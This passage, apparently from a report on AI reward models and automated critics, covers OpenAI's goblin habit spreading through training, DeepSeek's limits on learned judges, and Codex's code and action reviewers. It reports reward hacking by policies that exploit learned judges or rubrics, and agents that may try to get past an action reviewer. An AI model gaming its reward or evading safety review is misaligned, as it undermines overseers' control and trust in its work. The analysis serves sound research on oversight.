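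The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy was instructed to use playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared the scores of training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

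OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. But as mentions rose in those outputs during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. The company thinks a loop then reinforced the habit:

1. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins.
2. The model mentioned goblins more often.
3. Some of its responses became examples for later training.
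4. Models trained on those examples found the habit still easier to pick up.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

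This case is better evidence about a particular reward than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared how the reward scored similar outputs and tracked the habit during training. However, OpenAI did not retrain a model without the reward. In the training experiments, faults stayed in a policy after its critic was removed. Here the fault also seems to have passed to a later model through its training data. Searching for one odd word was enough to find this fault, but would not find a subtler habit such as agreeing too readily.

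### Leaving learned judges out of training

Some laboratories have responded to these risks by limiting what learned reward models may score. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its reasons for doing so in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic, using two rewards that a program could compute, one for a correct result and one for the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

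DeepSeek used no neural reward model for these tasks because it had observed that policies learn to exploit such models in large training runs. Retraining the reward model would also have required more computation and complicated the process. The company had tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the result. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, from the first version of DeepSeek's report, that DeepSeek abandoned them early in the project. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and DeepSeek concluded that a model-based reward for steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

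Programs can't score everything users want, though. For the finished R1, DeepSeek also trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. That earlier model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that it would not favour whichever came first. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. It used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

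The table shows some results from before and after that stage.

| Test | How it is scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | An AI judge's preferences | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | An AI judge's preferences | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Known answers | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Expert science questions | Known answers | 71.2 | 71.5 |

Brief training with learned rewards evidently did not damage R1's reasoning. The large gains are harder to interpret, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to create the preferences for its helpfulness model. R1 may have become more helpful, better at satisfying this kind of judge, or both. The final stage also included rule-based rewards, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward models.

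DeepSeek had been less strict earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules where possible and a learned reward model elsewhere, including for checking free-form answers against a reference. To make the reward model harder to exploit, DeepSeek trained it on examples that included the reasoning behind each score. Even for R1, DeepSeek used an AI judge on some reasoning tasks. When it selected worked examples for R1 to imitate, it used V3 to compare some answers with the correct ones. Judging is easier when the correct answer is provided, and V3 was only filtering finished examples.

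### What newer model reports describe

Reports from 2026 describe a return to learned judges in a different form. The *GLM-5* report (2026) describes a mixture of three kinds of reward: rules, outcome reward models, which score the result, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement. Outcome reward models are more open to reward hacking, while generative ones are harder to exploit but less consistent.

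Even a check that runs code can be wrong. GLM-5's developers found that the isolated environments where coding agents work sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. Counting these crashes as the agent's failures would penalise good work, so the developers recorded the cause of each failure and excluded failures that came from the environment.

DeepSeek has gone further with generative judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model, which needs many human ratings and returns only a number. For tasks without a simple check, the policy itself now judges the outputs using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek argues that the judge can then use the policy's full reasoning ability and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

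Such a judge may share the policy's mistakes. In the self-refinement experiments, models often overrated their own work, and training a policy on its own judgements could reward that bias. Rubrics and human annotations give DeepSeek's judge some outside guidance, and training it to judge may make it more accurate than an untrained model. The company calls the resulting scores "highly robust", but its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge, which would be the useful test.

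Training against a rubric can also make a model's answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but notes that laboratories often document these practices only in part. The reports are good evidence of what experienced developers found workable, but much weaker evidence that one kind of reward improved a model, since successive models also differ in size, data and training method.

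### A code reviewer that people read

Many programmers now see automated critique every day in code review. When someone opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, an AI reviewer comments on possible faults before the change goes in.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex. CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic from 2024, influenced the researchers' methods, but they considered it unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks. The newer reviewer can read the whole repository and run the code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

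They deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults in order to keep false alarms rare, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They judge a comment by its expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making when this is above zero. If S is the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm, that means

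P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. These figures are only for illustration.

| Time saved if the comment is correct | Share of comments that must be correct |
|---:|---:|
| 2 hours | 12% |
| 1 hour | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 100% |

Whether a critique is worth reading depends on how serious the fault is as well as how likely the critique is to be right. It can make sense to read a warning about a serious fault even if the warning is probably wrong, and to skip a correct remark about a spelling mistake in a private notebook.

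OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses in training, preferring false alarms to missed errors. This is consistent with the training experiments, in which wrong approvals usually did more damage. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using the same critic for training and deployment.

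By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to them were positive. Neither figure shows how many comments were right. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a real fault that isn't worth fixing, and people who leave a reaction may differ from those who don't. The researchers also report that fewer accepted changes needed a later bug fix. This is a closer measure of quality, but they give no figure, and improvements in the models that write the code could have contributed.

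The reviewer and the code-writing agent use the same underlying model, so they might miss the same faults. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. OpenAI interprets the two rates as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. The gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging its own model's code, or that people respond differently to comments on code they did not write.

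In a separate test on faults that people had confirmed, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as it had less computation. This fits the idea of shared errors, but the two sets of faults may not have been equally difficult. The test also couldn't count faults that nobody had found.

### Reviewers in public repositories

Public code repositories let researchers study automated reviewers built by others. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examines 16 AI review tools on GitHub and compares responses to their comments with responses to human comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines developers' responses to 54,713 comments by three agents, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, in 341 repositories. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) considers how much of the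 agents' commentary is useful and how often the changes they review are accepted.

These studies are independent of the vendors and cover many projects, but they can't easily show whether an automated reviewer improved the code. A difficult change may attract more comments and also be less likely to succeed, making the comments look harmful. Projects that adopt a reviewer may also differ in other ways from those that don't. Researchers could avoid these problems by switching a reviewer on for a random half of a project's pull requests, then counting later bugs in both halves.

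AI can also help developers respond to review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* cites a Google tool that suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments, and reports that developers used these edits to resolve 7.5% of all comments.

### A reviewer that agents obey

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer deployed by OpenAI that gives feedback to an agent rather than a programmer. An agent may act on a bad comment that a programmer could dismiss, without anyone noticing. Codex normally works in a restricted environment and asks the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or rejects the request instead, and explains any rejection. Auto-review is meant to prevent harm such as leaked secrets or deleted data, not to improve the quality of the code.

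In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The automated reviewer rejected seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone. In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests from real use and caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far.

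Even with rates that good, most rejections can be mistaken if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the reviewer rejects 90% of those and 0.9% of the rest. It would stop nine dangerous actions and about 90 acceptable ones. The real share of mistaken rejections is unknown, partly because users sometimes approve requests they don't understand, which makes their approval an imperfect guide to what is safe.

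A mistaken rejection does limited harm if the agent can finish another way, and Codex did so in more than half of cases. However, the comparison with manual approval covers only interruptions, not task completion or time taken. An agent may also look for a way past the reviewer instead of a safer action. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for this and automatically end a run after repeated rejections, which also prevents the kind of loop Qwen got stuck in during the February experiments.
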